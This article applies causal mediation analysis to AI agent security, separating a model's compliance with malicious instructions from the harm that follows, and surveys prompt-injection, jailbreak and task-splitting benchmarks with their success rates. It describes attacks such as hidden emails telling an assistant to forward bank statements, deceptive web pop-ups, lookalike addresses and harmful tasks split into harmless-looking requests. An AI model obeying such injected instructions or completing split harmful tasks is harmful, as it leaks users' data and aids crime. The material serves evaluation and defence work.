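# Separating compliance from harm in AI model failures with causal mediation analysis

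## What is the difference between following a malicious instruction and causing harm?

Causal mediation analysis is a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. For example, if employers hire fewer women than men, some of the gap may come from differences in job qualifications and some directly from prejudice. *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (Pearl, 2014) uses this case to show why the division matters, because educational reform would shrink the part due to qualifications, while gender-blind hiring would shrink the part due to prejudice. AI models that take instructions raise a similar question. When a model follows a malicious instruction and its output hurts someone, compliance and harm occur together, but either can occur without the other.

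Suppose an assistant built on a language model can read its user's email and has a tool for sending messages. The user asks for a summary of the inbox, which includes an email from a stranger telling the assistant to forward the user's latest bank statement to an outside address. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with a similar setting. A simulated user asked for a summary of recent emails, and contestants wrote one of those emails to try to make the assistant send an unauthorised message.

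The assistant may find the statement and send it to the thief. It may try and fail because it mistypes the address, a filter stops the message, or it attaches the wrong file. It may ignore the instruction and summarise the inbox. Or it may refuse and still cause harm. In a hypothetical case, the assistant writes in its summary that it refused to forward the March statement, and quotes the account number and balance to identify the document. The summary then goes automatically to a channel that the whole office reads.

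Compliance (M = 1) means that the model tries to carry out the malicious instruction, even if it fails, and harm (Y = 1) means that the user suffers the loss.

| What happens | M | Y | Success, if an attempt is enough? | Success, if the transfer must go through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statement reaches the thief | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| The assistant tries, nothing arrives | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
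| The assistant ignores the instruction | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| The assistant refuses, and the refusal leaks the details | 0 | 1 | no | no |

Neither way of counting captures the bottom row. The row for failed attempts contains many real cases. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that about 29,000 distinct prompts in the contest made the assistant call the sending tool, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. Even those put little at risk, because in three of the four levels the message that contestants had to get out was the single word "confirmation".

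An agent (a model that acts through tools) can also comply with a malicious instruction long before it causes the resulting harm in the same run. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) never counts an attacker's message as the harm itself, because only the agent can carry out the harm. It therefore marks separately where an agent commits to a harmful goal and where a tool call completes it. In one example, the agent commits at message 25 to sending a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. It collects the passwords, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker only at message 68.

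A completed action also doesn't always cause a loss. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes another contest, run by the security company Gray Swan. One of its scenarios contains a hidden instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant can do both, and the user loses nothing if she remembers the deadline anyway.

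### Attacks and success rates

The inbox attack is a prompt injection, a malicious instruction that an attacker hides in material the model reads while working for someone else. It is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, compares this weakness to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into the data sent to a database. NIST calls attacks like the inbox one "indirect prompt injection" and classifies them separately from jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes a prompt to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse.

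After a prompt injection, the assistant's tool call can cause harm directly, whereas a jailbreak often produces only text, and any harm depends on what a person does with it. For the text to cause harm, it has to be correct, the person has to be able to use it, and it has to add something to what they could have found anyway.

Researchers summarise tests of both kinds with an attack success rate, the share of attacked runs that count as successes, but the criteria for success vary a good deal. In 32 of their 41 scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues required both a programmatic check that the agent had taken the harmful action and a passing score from a judge on whether its reply concealed this from the user. If an assistant took the harmful action and then told the user, the attack would have counted as a failure. The rate also depends on the denominator. They divided by all attempts and reported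 rates between 0.5% and 8.5% for different models, but contestants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging. The same 8,648 successes are 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions.

A single success rate also averages over attacks that cause very unequal losses. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports an average success rate of 57% across five injection tasks tried on one agent. One task was to send an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. Another was to email out the five largest files in the user's cloud drive, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average rose to 80% when the testers made 25 attempts at each task. A bank or hospital could use that increase to judge the risk from persistent attackers, but not to estimate how much it could lose.

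For jailbreaks, the count usually rests on a judge: a person, a text-matching rule or another language model that reads the response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, separate the judge's verdict from the true criterion that it stands in for. If α is the true share of successes, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

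where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. In their example two systems both have α = 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge errs in different directions on the two.

Even a perfect judge would not turn this into a measure of harm, because the true criterion in their framework is a function of the prompt and the response, so it classifies text. They note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal. Some of the "harmful" prompts in use ask for nothing dangerous; one published set includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. If a model answers that request, it has complied and the benchmark records a success, even though nobody is worse off.

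### The causal vocabulary

In causal terms, the malicious instruction is the treatment, X. X is 1 when the model's input contains the instruction and 0 when a matched neutral text replaces it. Harm is the outcome, Y. Compliance, M, is the mediator between them.

```
            C
          /   \
         v     v
X -----> M --> Y
|              ^
|______________|

X  malicious instruction     M  compliance
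Y  harm                      C  confounder
```

The long arrow at the bottom represents all the ways the instruction affects harm other than through the model's compliance, such as through the account number in the refusal.

C is a confounder, something that influences both compliance and harm. Suppose some of the inboxes belong to accountants. Accountants routinely get requests to forward statements, so the assistant is more likely to comply with a malicious one. Their inboxes also hold many clients' statements, so any leak causes larger losses. Part of the association between compliance and heavy losses would then come from the kind of inbox.

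This is why causal analysis distinguishes intervention from observation. Observing means sorting cases by what happened in them, while intervening means setting a variable from outside. In Pearl's example, motivated students sign up for an optional course, so comparing them with the other students measures the effect of motivation as well as the course. Assigning students at random removes this problem. An experimenter can likewise choose at random which inboxes receive the malicious email.

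But randomising the treatment does not randomise the mediator. Suppose we compare attacked and unattacked runs in which the assistant forwarded nothing. Without an attack, nearly every run qualifies, including those with accountants' inboxes. Under attack, many of the accountants' inboxes are excluded because the assistant complied. The remaining attacked runs will therefore look safer than they should, regardless of what the instruction does when the model resists it. Pearl makes the general point that holding a mediator such as compliance equal in the analysis only matches cases that happen to share a value and does not physically disable the path.

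A counterfactual describes what would have happened in one particular run if one stated thing had been different. For example, if the assistant forwarded the statement, we can ask whether the statement would still have leaked if the email had been about lunch. A randomised experiment gives the average difference between the two conditions, but it does not show the same run under both. Nobody can rerun history with human subjects, but there is more hope of rerunning a language model closely enough to make this comparison.

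### Harm compared with what?

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is itself a counterfactual. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a quantity. One fixes a default action, works out how well off the person would have been under it given what is known of the actual case, and counts only the shortfall:

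$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; u_{\text{default}} - u_{\text{actual}})\right]$$

Here u is the person's utility, a number that measures how well off she is, and the average is over the outcomes that might have happened under the default.

Their main example is medical. Half the patients with some disease die without treatment. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while a drastic one cures 80% and kills 20%. With either drug 80% of patients survive, so the drugs look the same in survival statistics. But the mild drug leaves nobody worse off than no treatment would, while the drastic one kills some patients who would have lived without it, 10% of the total. A judge who rates a model's response is like someone who sees only the survival figures, because the rating describes what the model produced, and harm in this sense also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

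The answer depends on what each drug is compared with. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, analyze the same drugs and conclude that the mild one harms 16% of patients and the drastic one 20%. Their baseline is a cured patient, and they count everyone the drastic drug kills, including those the disease would have killed anyway. They also compare the mild drug with every alternative, not only with no treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die on the mild drug, 80% would have survived on the drastic one, which gives 16%. They object that if the baseline is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by letting the default vary with the question, so that a doctor who withholds the standard drug is compared with one who gives it.

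The companion paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), makes the baseline a level of well-being instead of an action. An event harms someone only if it causes her to end up below a default level, and worse off than some alternative would have left her. A diner who leaves no tip harms an American waiter, who can normally count on one, but not a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips, although the causal structure is identical. Similarly, if the assistant notices the attack in the inbox, stops, and delivers no summary, a user who could easily read the emails herself loses only a convenience. But a user who relies on the summary for her deadlines, and misses one, has a fair claim to have been harmed, even though the assistant never complied with the malicious instruction.

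The baseline for an email containing a malicious instruction, X = 0, is a neutral email of the same length and form. Removing the email would be simpler, but it would also shorten the input and remove a distraction, so some of the difference between the two conditions would have nothing to do with malice.

One can also compare the outcome with what the attacker could have done without the model. This matters most for jailbreaks, since an answer available in any library adds little to the danger. However, a simple counterfactual test has trouble with what philosophers call preemption. For example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs a moment before Eve would have robbed him. Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, so by this test Alice did him no harm, which is hard to accept. Richens and colleagues hold fixed the fact that Eve stole nothing, compare how Bob would then have fared without Alice,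 and conclude that Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues reach the same verdict through a definition of causation that also holds chosen facts at their actual values. They object that choosing which causal paths to count gives a modeller too much freedom to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues regard that choice as part of the question, because they find pairs of stories that have the same causal model but call for different verdicts.

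For AI models, whether to hold the attacker's other options fixed probably depends on the purpose of the analysis. An analyst asking whether an answer hurt a particular victim would hold them fixed. A company deciding whether to release the model would want to consider what the attacker would do without it, since withholding the model doesn't help the victim if the attacker switches to a search engine.

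Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and its default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The average effect of X on Y is also a net figure, so it can hide some of the harm. If the malicious email makes the assistant more cautious in some runs, and the assistant avoids a mistake it would otherwise have made, those runs offset some of the thefts in the average.

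In the inbox example, some of the instruction's effect comes from runs in which the assistant tried to forward the statement, and some, perhaps very little, comes from leaks and disruptions in runs in which it did not try. Under what conditions, if any, can the effect of X on Y be divided into a part due to compliance and a remainder?

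## How far apart are compliance and harm in tests of AI agents?

Several tests of AI agents record whether the agent began to do what the attacker wanted and whether the attacker succeeded in getting it. The gap between these two rates is wide for some models and attacks and almost zero for others. A wide gap can have causes that have little to do with safety.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

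WASP, a benchmark that Ivan Evtimov and colleagues released in 2025, tests agents that browse the web. The agent works on copies of Reddit and GitLab, a code-sharing site. The user gives it a small task, such as commenting on a post, and the post contains an injection. The attacker's goals range from posting a political slogan to deleting a project. An attack counts as an "intermediate" success if it diverts the agent from the user's task, and as an "end-to-end" success if the attacker reaches the goal.

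*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for models from 2024 and 2025, and the share of ordinary web tasks each agent completed.

| Model | Agent diverted | Attacker's goal reached | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.1% | 14.3% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.2% | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.9% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.2% | 1.2% | 59.5% |
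| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 59.5% |

The attack rates are all consistent with a total of 84 attacks, so 1.2% is probably one attack. If so, Llama-3.3-70B started 17 attacks and finished two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash started 37 and finished 12. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 show no gap between starting and finishing attacks because they hardly ever started one.

GPT-4o completed only a third of the ordinary tasks, so it would probably have failed many of the attacker's tasks even if it had been willing to do them. Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) raise a related problem with WASP's design in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. The user's tasks take one or two steps, while some of the attacks take many steps across several pages. An agent may therefore appear to resist an attack only because following it is too much work. This apparent resistance would shrink as agents got better at long tasks.

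Seip and colleagues adapted 42 of the tasks to separate robustness from effort. They placed the attacker's goal on the current page, one page away, or several pages away, and also added an attack that succeeds as soon as the agent opens the attacker's link. Without special defences, an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B fell to 4.8% of these attacks in at least one of three runs, and one running on GPT-5.6-Luna fell to 7.1% in a single run. The same agents fell to 46.2% and 38.5% of attacks on 65 other tasks in which the injection presents the harmful action as a step that the user's task requires. These scores show only whether each attack succeeded, so the agents may have started on more of the second kind, finished more of those they started, or both.

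*ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured engagement and attack success separately for eight models on nine simulated websites. Most of its attacks put content on a page that invites the agent to click a button or link, and a click counts as engagement. An attack counts as successful if a program that inspects the website at the end of the run finds that the attacker's objective was met, such as a changed account setting. Agents engaged with 52.4% of the pop-up attacks, but only 17.1% of those attacks succeeded. The engagement and success rates were 47.0% and 17.8% for warning banners, 34.6% and 13.9% for advertisements, and 25.8% and 15.9% for instructions in ordinary page content.

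Engagement rates are a poor guide to which model is safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 engaged with more of the pop-ups than GLM-5V-Turbo did (75.8% versus 63.1%), but attacks on it succeeded less often (14.0% versus 37.9%). This may be partly because a click is weak evidence of compliance. The pop-ups are typically disguised as a security check or some other required step, so an agent may click in good faith and then ignore the real instruction on the next page.

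An agent can also comply without clicking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an engagement rate of zero for instructions in ordinary page content, but 2.2% of those attacks succeeded against it. Because some attacks succeed without engagement, dividing 17.1 by 52.4 gives only a rough idea of how often an engaged agent carries out the attack. GPT-6.1 Sol engaged with at most 5.4% of any type of web page attack, but 32.5% of attacks on it succeeded when the attacker's text was appended to the user's instruction.

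Some attacks cause harm without diverting the agent from its task. In another set of tests by Seip and colleagues, the injection swaps a value that the user's task needs, such as a colleague's address. Claude Sonnet 5 sent a sales report to an impostor's lookalike address while trying to do what the user had asked. A score for diversion would miss this attack, even though the attacker got the report.

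Neither score in Huang and colleagues measures the damage to the user's own task. Agents completed 61.9% of users' tasks on clean pages and 44.4% under attack. This 17.5-point drop is a loss to users even when the attacker gains nothing. However, harmless pop-ups may have caused some of the same drop, because the comparison is with clean pages rather than pages with harmless pop-ups.

### Refusals and failed attempts

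When an attack fails, the agent may have refused, or it may have tried and failed. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) separates these cases with a benchmark called DecompBench, in which the user is the attacker. The 253 tasks include data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records, all in a simulated office with databases, code repositories and chat. Each agent received every task both as a single request and split into about six requests that look harmless on their own.

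A task counts as a full success only if the agent passes every checkpoint, most of which are automatic checks on what has changed in the environment. Any other task counts as a refusal if the agent declined any part of it, and otherwise as a failed attempt.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8%. When the tasks were split, the same six refused 5.5% to 16.6% and completed 42.7% to 68.3%. Across all seven agents, refusals made up 2.8% to 32.1% of the split tasks that did not fully succeed, and the rest were failed attempts.

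Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7% of the split tasks, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, completed 68.3%. About two thirds of this difference comes from failed attempts. Opus 5 tried and failed on another 42.7% of the tasks, against 26.1% for GPT-5-mini. The rest comes from refusals, at 14.6% against 5.7%, so the difference should not be credited mainly to better safety training. After reading the logs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the newest models' failures to overthinking.

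They also tested a small Llama model whose tendency to refuse had been removed. It refused none of the 253 whole tasks, so M in the causal diagram was 1 in every run, but it completed none of them and so never reached the attacker's full goal.

A failed attempt can still do damage. When GPT-5-mini failed at a split task, its first error came in the last third of the sequence 57% of the time, after it had worked through the earlier steps. Opus 5 refused all but nine of the whole tasks but still passed 13.7% of all checkpoints. Nine tasks can hardly account for that many, so some checkpoints must have passed in runs where it refused. It may have done part of the work before refusing, or some of the conditions may have held without any action by the agent.

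The fall in refusals may not explain all of the rise in completed crimes, because splitting a task also makes it easier: each request involves less work. Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent that refused least, completed about 21% of the whole tasks that it did not refuse and about 33% of the split ones. Splitting therefore seems to have changed both how often agents complied and how often they succeeded when they did, and the success rate combines the two.

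### Harm with and without a tool call

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) examines what happens when an agent does not act. Its protocol, ADMIT, gives the agent a single tool, which fetches the text of a web page. In each of 296 tests, the user asks the agent to use a named page to fulfil a harmful request derived from HarmBench, a widely used collection. The agent either reads the page with the tool before answering or answers without calling the tool. In both cases, GPT-4o rates the response from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counts as harm.

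The total then has two parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call})$$

The first product is the harm done through the tool call, and the second is the harm done without it. An evaluation that scores only what follows a tool call omits the second.

| Model | Runs with a call | Harmful, of runs with a call | Harm through the call | Harm without it | Total |
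|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 68.7% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% | 76.8% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% | 60.1% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% | 51.1% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% | 86.8% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% | 78.2% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |

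Mistral-7B called the tool in only 23 runs, and all 23 responses were harmful. Judged only by harm through the call, it is by far the safest of the seven models. But it answered many of the other requests from memory, and 64.5% of its 273 responses without a call were harmful. Those harmful responses make up 59.5% of all its runs and bring its total harm rate to 67.2%, the third highest in the table.

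Mistral-7B is an extreme case. Harm without a call adds an average of 11.2 points across the seven models, but only about 3 when Mistral-7B is excluded. Still, we can't tell in advance which models will behave like it. Nawal and colleagues also tested three closed models, but for these they report only the harm through the call. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 7.8% on that measure, the same as Mistral-7B, but its total harm rate is unknown.

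A tool call differs from compliance, M. When Mistral-7B answers a harmful request from memory, it complies without fetching the web page. Its 59.5% is therefore harm without a call, but the model complied in most or all of those cases. Conversely, 33.6% of the calls the seven models made on harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. Fetching a page also harms nobody in itself, since the tool can only read.

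The judge's verdict is also not quite the same as harm, Y. A response can score 3 for offering related content without precautions, even if nothing in it is glaringly inappropriate. If harm requires a score of 4, the average rate after a call drops from 74.5% to 59.5%, and for Llama-3.2-3B it drops from 51.1% to 17.9%. The looser threshold therefore partly measures whether the model went along with the request, which is closer to compliance. ADMIT works well for its purpose of dividing bad responses by the route that led to them.

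### What changes the decision to call

The models called the tool in 95% to 100% of runs when the user asked for a summary of the same page, so something in the harmful requests made them call it less often. To find out what, Nawal and colleagues divided each of 147 requests into a topic (such as a controlled substance), an operation (explain how to produce it) and a degree of detail (step by step). They then had GPT-4o write eight versions of each request, one for every combination of parts kept or made neutral.

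The effect of the operation is the average change in the call rate when the harmful operation replaces a neutral one, over the four combinations of the other two parts. Averaged over the seven models, the changes were as follows:

| Other parts of the request | Calls, neutral operation | Calls, harmful operation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral topic, no detail | 86.3% | 74.0% | −12.3 points |
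| Neutral topic, detail | 83.3% | 70.6% | −12.7 points |
| Harmful topic, no detail | 84.8% | 66.3% | −18.5 points |
| Harmful topic, detail | 81.6% | 48.8% | −32.8 points |

The operation changes the call rate by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. It matters far more when the rest of the request is harmful too, as the table shows. The effect also varies by model, and the harmful operation cut Llama-3.2-3B's call rate by 40.1 points but raised Mistral-7B's by 6.1.

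Because the experimenters chose the wording themselves, this is causal evidence that wording affects whether a model calls the tool. It is less clear which feature of the wording caused the difference. The rewritten requests differ in vocabulary and sometimes sound less natural, and Nawal and colleagues do not attribute the 19 points to harmfulness alone. The topic alone seems to deter few models. In a further test, the user asked about the same harmful topic for a protective or educational purpose, and six of the seven models called the tool almost every time.

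They also looked for the decision in the models' internal activity. They took the average difference in this activity between requests with and without the harmful operation, and removed that component while the model handled new requests. This raised the call rate by 2.0 to 9.5 points in four of the seven models, compared with removing a random component. In a separate test, they strengthened or weakened the component associated with written refusals, by an amount chosen for each model. The effect on the call rate ranged from a 71.4-point drop to an 11.9-point rise. Written refusals and tool calls are evidently connected, but the connection differs between models.

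If refusing in words were strongly connected to refusing to act, training a model to do the first should also stop it from calling tools for harmful purposes. Nawal and colleagues trained each model on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary exchanges, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, this training also reduced the rate of tool calls on harmful requests, from 70.3% to 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5% to 29.7% in Hermes-3, and from 89.9% to 28.4% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still called the tool for at least 94.9% of the harmless summaries.

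The other four models did not give a clean result. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also fewer harmless ones. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, and Qwen2.5-7B began to produce calls over and over. This is pilot evidence, from one training recipe and one run per model, and it covers only tool calls. A Mistral-7B that never calls the tool scores perfectly on harm through calls but could still answer most harmful requests from memory.

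Two simple defences, a safety warning in the instructions and a tool description that discourages unsafe use, together cut harmful tool calls by 14.2 points on average across six models. How much harm the defences prevented depends on what the models did instead of making those calls.

### Why these shares are not effects

The ADMIT equation holds for any yes-or-no feature of a run. If we split the same harm according to whether the response has an even number of words, the two products would still add up to the total. So getting the right total is not evidence that the call causes any of the harm.

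Llama-3.1-8B called the tool in 70.3% of runs, and 60.1% of those runs ended in harm, so 42.2% of all runs had both a call and harm. None of its responses without a call were harmful, but this doesn't show that blocking the tool would eliminate the harm. In the runs without a call, the model chose not to call, probably often because it was unwilling to help. The runs with a call involve other requests, which it was more inclined to help with, and it might have answered those from memory if the tool had been blocked.

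Suppose that blocking the tool changes nothing in the runs where the model would not have called it anyway. Let q be the share of the other runs that would still end in harm. Then

$$P(\text{harm if calls are blocked}) = P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm}\mid\text{no call}) + P(\text{call})\,q$$

For Llama-3.1-8B the first product is zero, so the result is 0.703 × q. If q is 0, blocking the tool prevents all the harm. If q is 0.601, equal to the harm rate with the tool, blocking it prevents none. If the web pages had been making the answers milder, q could be above 0.601, and blocking the tool would increase harm. The observed rates therefore leave the effect of blocking the tool almost entirely uncertain for Llama-3.1-8B. For Mistral-7B the result is between 59.5% and about 67% whatever q is, because the model rarely called the tool.

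If an inbox assistant complies in 20% of attacked runs and half of those end in a loss, then 10% of runs involve both compliance and a loss. Preventing compliance would prevent all of these losses only if none would have happened anyway. A refusal that quotes the user's account number, for example, could also lead to a loss. We cannot estimate how many losses would have happened anyway from the runs in which the assistant did not comply, because a smaller share of those runs involve accountants' inboxes, where losses are larger.

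The missing quantity, q, is a counterfactual, but for a tool call, researchers can estimate it directly by removing the tool, rerunning the requests on which the model called it, and counting how many responses are still harmful.

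## How does mediation analysis divide the effect of an instruction?

Measuring how much harm compliance causes would require comparing attacked runs with how the same runs would have gone if the assistant had not complied. Mediation analysis now defines direct and indirect effects through such comparisons. For most of its history, it used regression coefficients instead, which are unreliable when the treatment changes the mediator's effect on the outcome.

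### From coefficients to counterfactuals

The method grew out of path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A 1986 paper by Reuben Baron and David Kenny made it popular in the social sciences. In its simplest form, the analyst assumes two linear equations:

$$M = \alpha X + U_M, \qquad Y = \beta X + \gamma M + U_Y$$

Each U stands for all the other causes of its variable. The treatment raises M by α, and each unit of M raises Y by γ, so the indirect effect is the product αγ. The direct effect is β, and the total effect is β + αγ.

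The product makes sense only if γ is the same with and without the treatment. In 2014 Pearl used invented figures for a training programme that also encourages students to do homework. The programme raises the share of students who do more than three hours of homework a week from 40% to 75%. With neither the programme nor the homework, 20% of students pass the exam. Homework alone raises this to 30%, the programme alone to 40%, and both together to 80%.

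Homework therefore adds 40 points to the pass rate inside the programme but only 10 points outside it. Multiplying these effects by the 35-point rise in homework gives an indirect effect of 14 points using the first figure or 3.5 using the second. A regression with a single coefficient for homework averages the two homework effects, with weights that depend on how many students are in each group. The estimated indirect effect is then about 8 points if the groups are equal in size and about 13 if nine students in ten take the programme, even though the programme is the same in both cases.

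Statisticians call this situation an interaction between treatment and mediator. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019) list the absence of this interaction as one of the conditions under which the product equals a causal indirect effect, and they consider that condition too restrictive. They also found that less than 4% of mediation analyses in top psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018 used the causal approach.

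That approach starts from counterfactuals. Its first major result, in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992), was that randomising the treatment is not enough to separate direct from indirect effects. If treatment and mediator interact, even randomising both is not enough without further assumptions. Researchers can still estimate how much of the harm they would prevent by controlling the mediator. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected the natural effects defined below for nine years because these effects seemed to have no empirical content. Interest revived after *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gave conditions under which they can be identified from data.

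### Direct and indirect effects

For a given run, let M(x) be whether the assistant would comply if the instruction were set to x, and Y(x) whether harm would follow. Y(x, m) is the harm if the instruction were set to x and compliance to m. The symbol E means the average over runs. The total effect is

$$\text{TE} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)]$$

A controlled direct effect compares the same two conditions while holding compliance at one fixed value in every run:

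$$\text{CDE}(m) = E[Y(1,m)] - E[Y(0,m)]$$

CDE(0) is the effect of the malicious email on an assistant that never attempts the transfer. CDE(1) is its effect on an assistant that always attempts it, with or without the email. M must mean attempting the same action, here sending the statement to the same outside address, whether or not anyone asked for it. Otherwise, M would have no value in unattacked runs. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart exclude mediators that exist under only one condition, such as attendance at course sessions, because these require a different method.

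The natural effects let compliance vary from run to run. They rely on a hybrid, Y(1, M(0)), which is the harm that would follow if the malicious email were present but the assistant complied only where it would have done so without it. The natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect are

$$\text{NDE} = E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]$$

$$\text{NIE} = E[Y(1,M(1))] - E[Y(1,M(0))]$$

When we add these, the hybrid term cancels and leaves E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]. This is the total effect, because setting compliance to the value it would have taken anyway changes nothing. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) point out in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that the sum holds with or without interactions, because the definitions assume no particular model.

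Controlled and natural direct effects can differ sharply. In 2001 Pearl described a drug that causes headaches, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug works for this patient only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because it holds aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none. But if a doctor gives the patient aspirin whether or not they take the drug, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect is large.

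Which effect matters depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe aspirin alongside the drug needs the controlled direct effects. A manufacturer that wants to remove the headache the drug causes needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take aspirin for other headaches. Holding compliance fixed switches off the path through compliance, which leaves the direct effect. There is no controlled indirect effect, because no variable in the diagram can be held fixed to switch off the direct arrow.

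To compute the natural effects from data, we need the average of the hybrid. The mediation formula supplies it:

$$E[Y(x,M(x'))] = \sum_{c}\sum_{m} E[Y \mid x,m,c]\; P(m \mid x',c)\; P(c)$$

For each kind of inbox c, the formula combines the harm rates from runs with instruction x and the compliance rates from runs with instruction x′, then averages the results over the kinds of inbox. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives four assumptions for the formula. Three of them amount to treating both the instruction and compliance as randomly assigned among similar inboxes.

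### The inbox in numbers

In an invented example, the inbox assistant complies in 40% of runs when the malicious email is present and never attempts the transfer when it is absent. Harm follows in 60% of the attacked runs where the assistant complies and in 5% of those where it does not. With a neutral email, harm follows in 2% of runs, perhaps because a summary sometimes leaves out something important.

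| | Runs | Harm rate | Harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack, assistant complies | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Attack, assistant does not comply | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| No attack | 100 | 2% | 2 |

We assume that nothing influences both compliance and harm, so the accountants' inboxes, for example, are no different from the rest. The harm rate is then 27% with the attack and 2% without it, so the total effect is 25 percentage points.

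For the hybrid, the mediation formula combines the harm rates under attack with the compliance rate under no attack. That compliance rate is zero, so the hybrid is simply the 5% harm rate of attacked runs without compliance. The two natural effects follow:

$$\text{NDE} = 0.05 - 0.02 = 0.03$$

$$\text{NIE} = 0.27 - 0.05 = 0.40 \times (0.60 - 0.05) = 0.22$$

So 22 of the 25 percentage points pass through compliance and 3 do not. If the assistant still received the malicious emails but never acted on them, and nothing else changed, harm would fall from 27 runs in a hundred to 5. Two of those 5 would have happened with a neutral email too.

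The assistant complied in 40 runs, and 24 of them ended in harm. But 2 of those 40 runs (5%) would have ended in harm even if the assistant had not complied, so the indirect effect is 22 points, not 24.

The direct effect, 3 points, matches the 3 harmful runs without compliance only by coincidence. With a neutral email, 2% of the 60 runs without compliance would have been harmful anyway, which accounts for 1.2 of the 3. The attack added the other 1.8. The remaining 1.2 points of the direct effect come from the 40 runs in which the assistant complied, because the email would have raised their harm rate from 2% to 5% even if the assistant had resisted.

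These 3 points could come from refusals that leak account details, or from runs where the attack stops the assistant from delivering the summary.

Because the assistant never attempts the transfer unprompted, the natural direct effect here equals the controlled direct effect with compliance held at zero, CDE(0). The indirect effect therefore equals the total effect minus CDE(0), which is the preventable part that Robins and Greenland showed how to estimate. The natural and controlled direct effects would differ if the assistant sometimes attempted the transfer without being told to.

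### When the instruction changes what compliance costs

An assistant might do so when the attacker wants it to leave something out. Suppose the attacker hides an instruction to omit an email about a deadline from the assistant's summary. The assistant sometimes makes that omission by mistake even without the instruction. The attacker's message also includes a false statement, visible to the user, that the deadline has moved to next week. The omission or the false date alone might do little damage, but together they might do a lot.

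The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed a four-way split that makes such interactions visible, and Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, set it out for yes-or-no variables. Write p₁₀ for the harm rate with the instruction but without compliance, and likewise for the other combinations. Let k₁ and k₀ be the compliance rates with and without the instruction. The interaction is

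$$I = p_{11} - p_{10} - p_{01} + p_{00}$$

It measures how far the harm from instruction and compliance together exceeds the sum of what each adds alone. If there is no confounding, the four parts of the total effect are as follows:

| Part | Formula | How the user comes to miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, CDE(0) | $p_{10} - p_{00}$ | She believes the false date, although the summary includes the real email |
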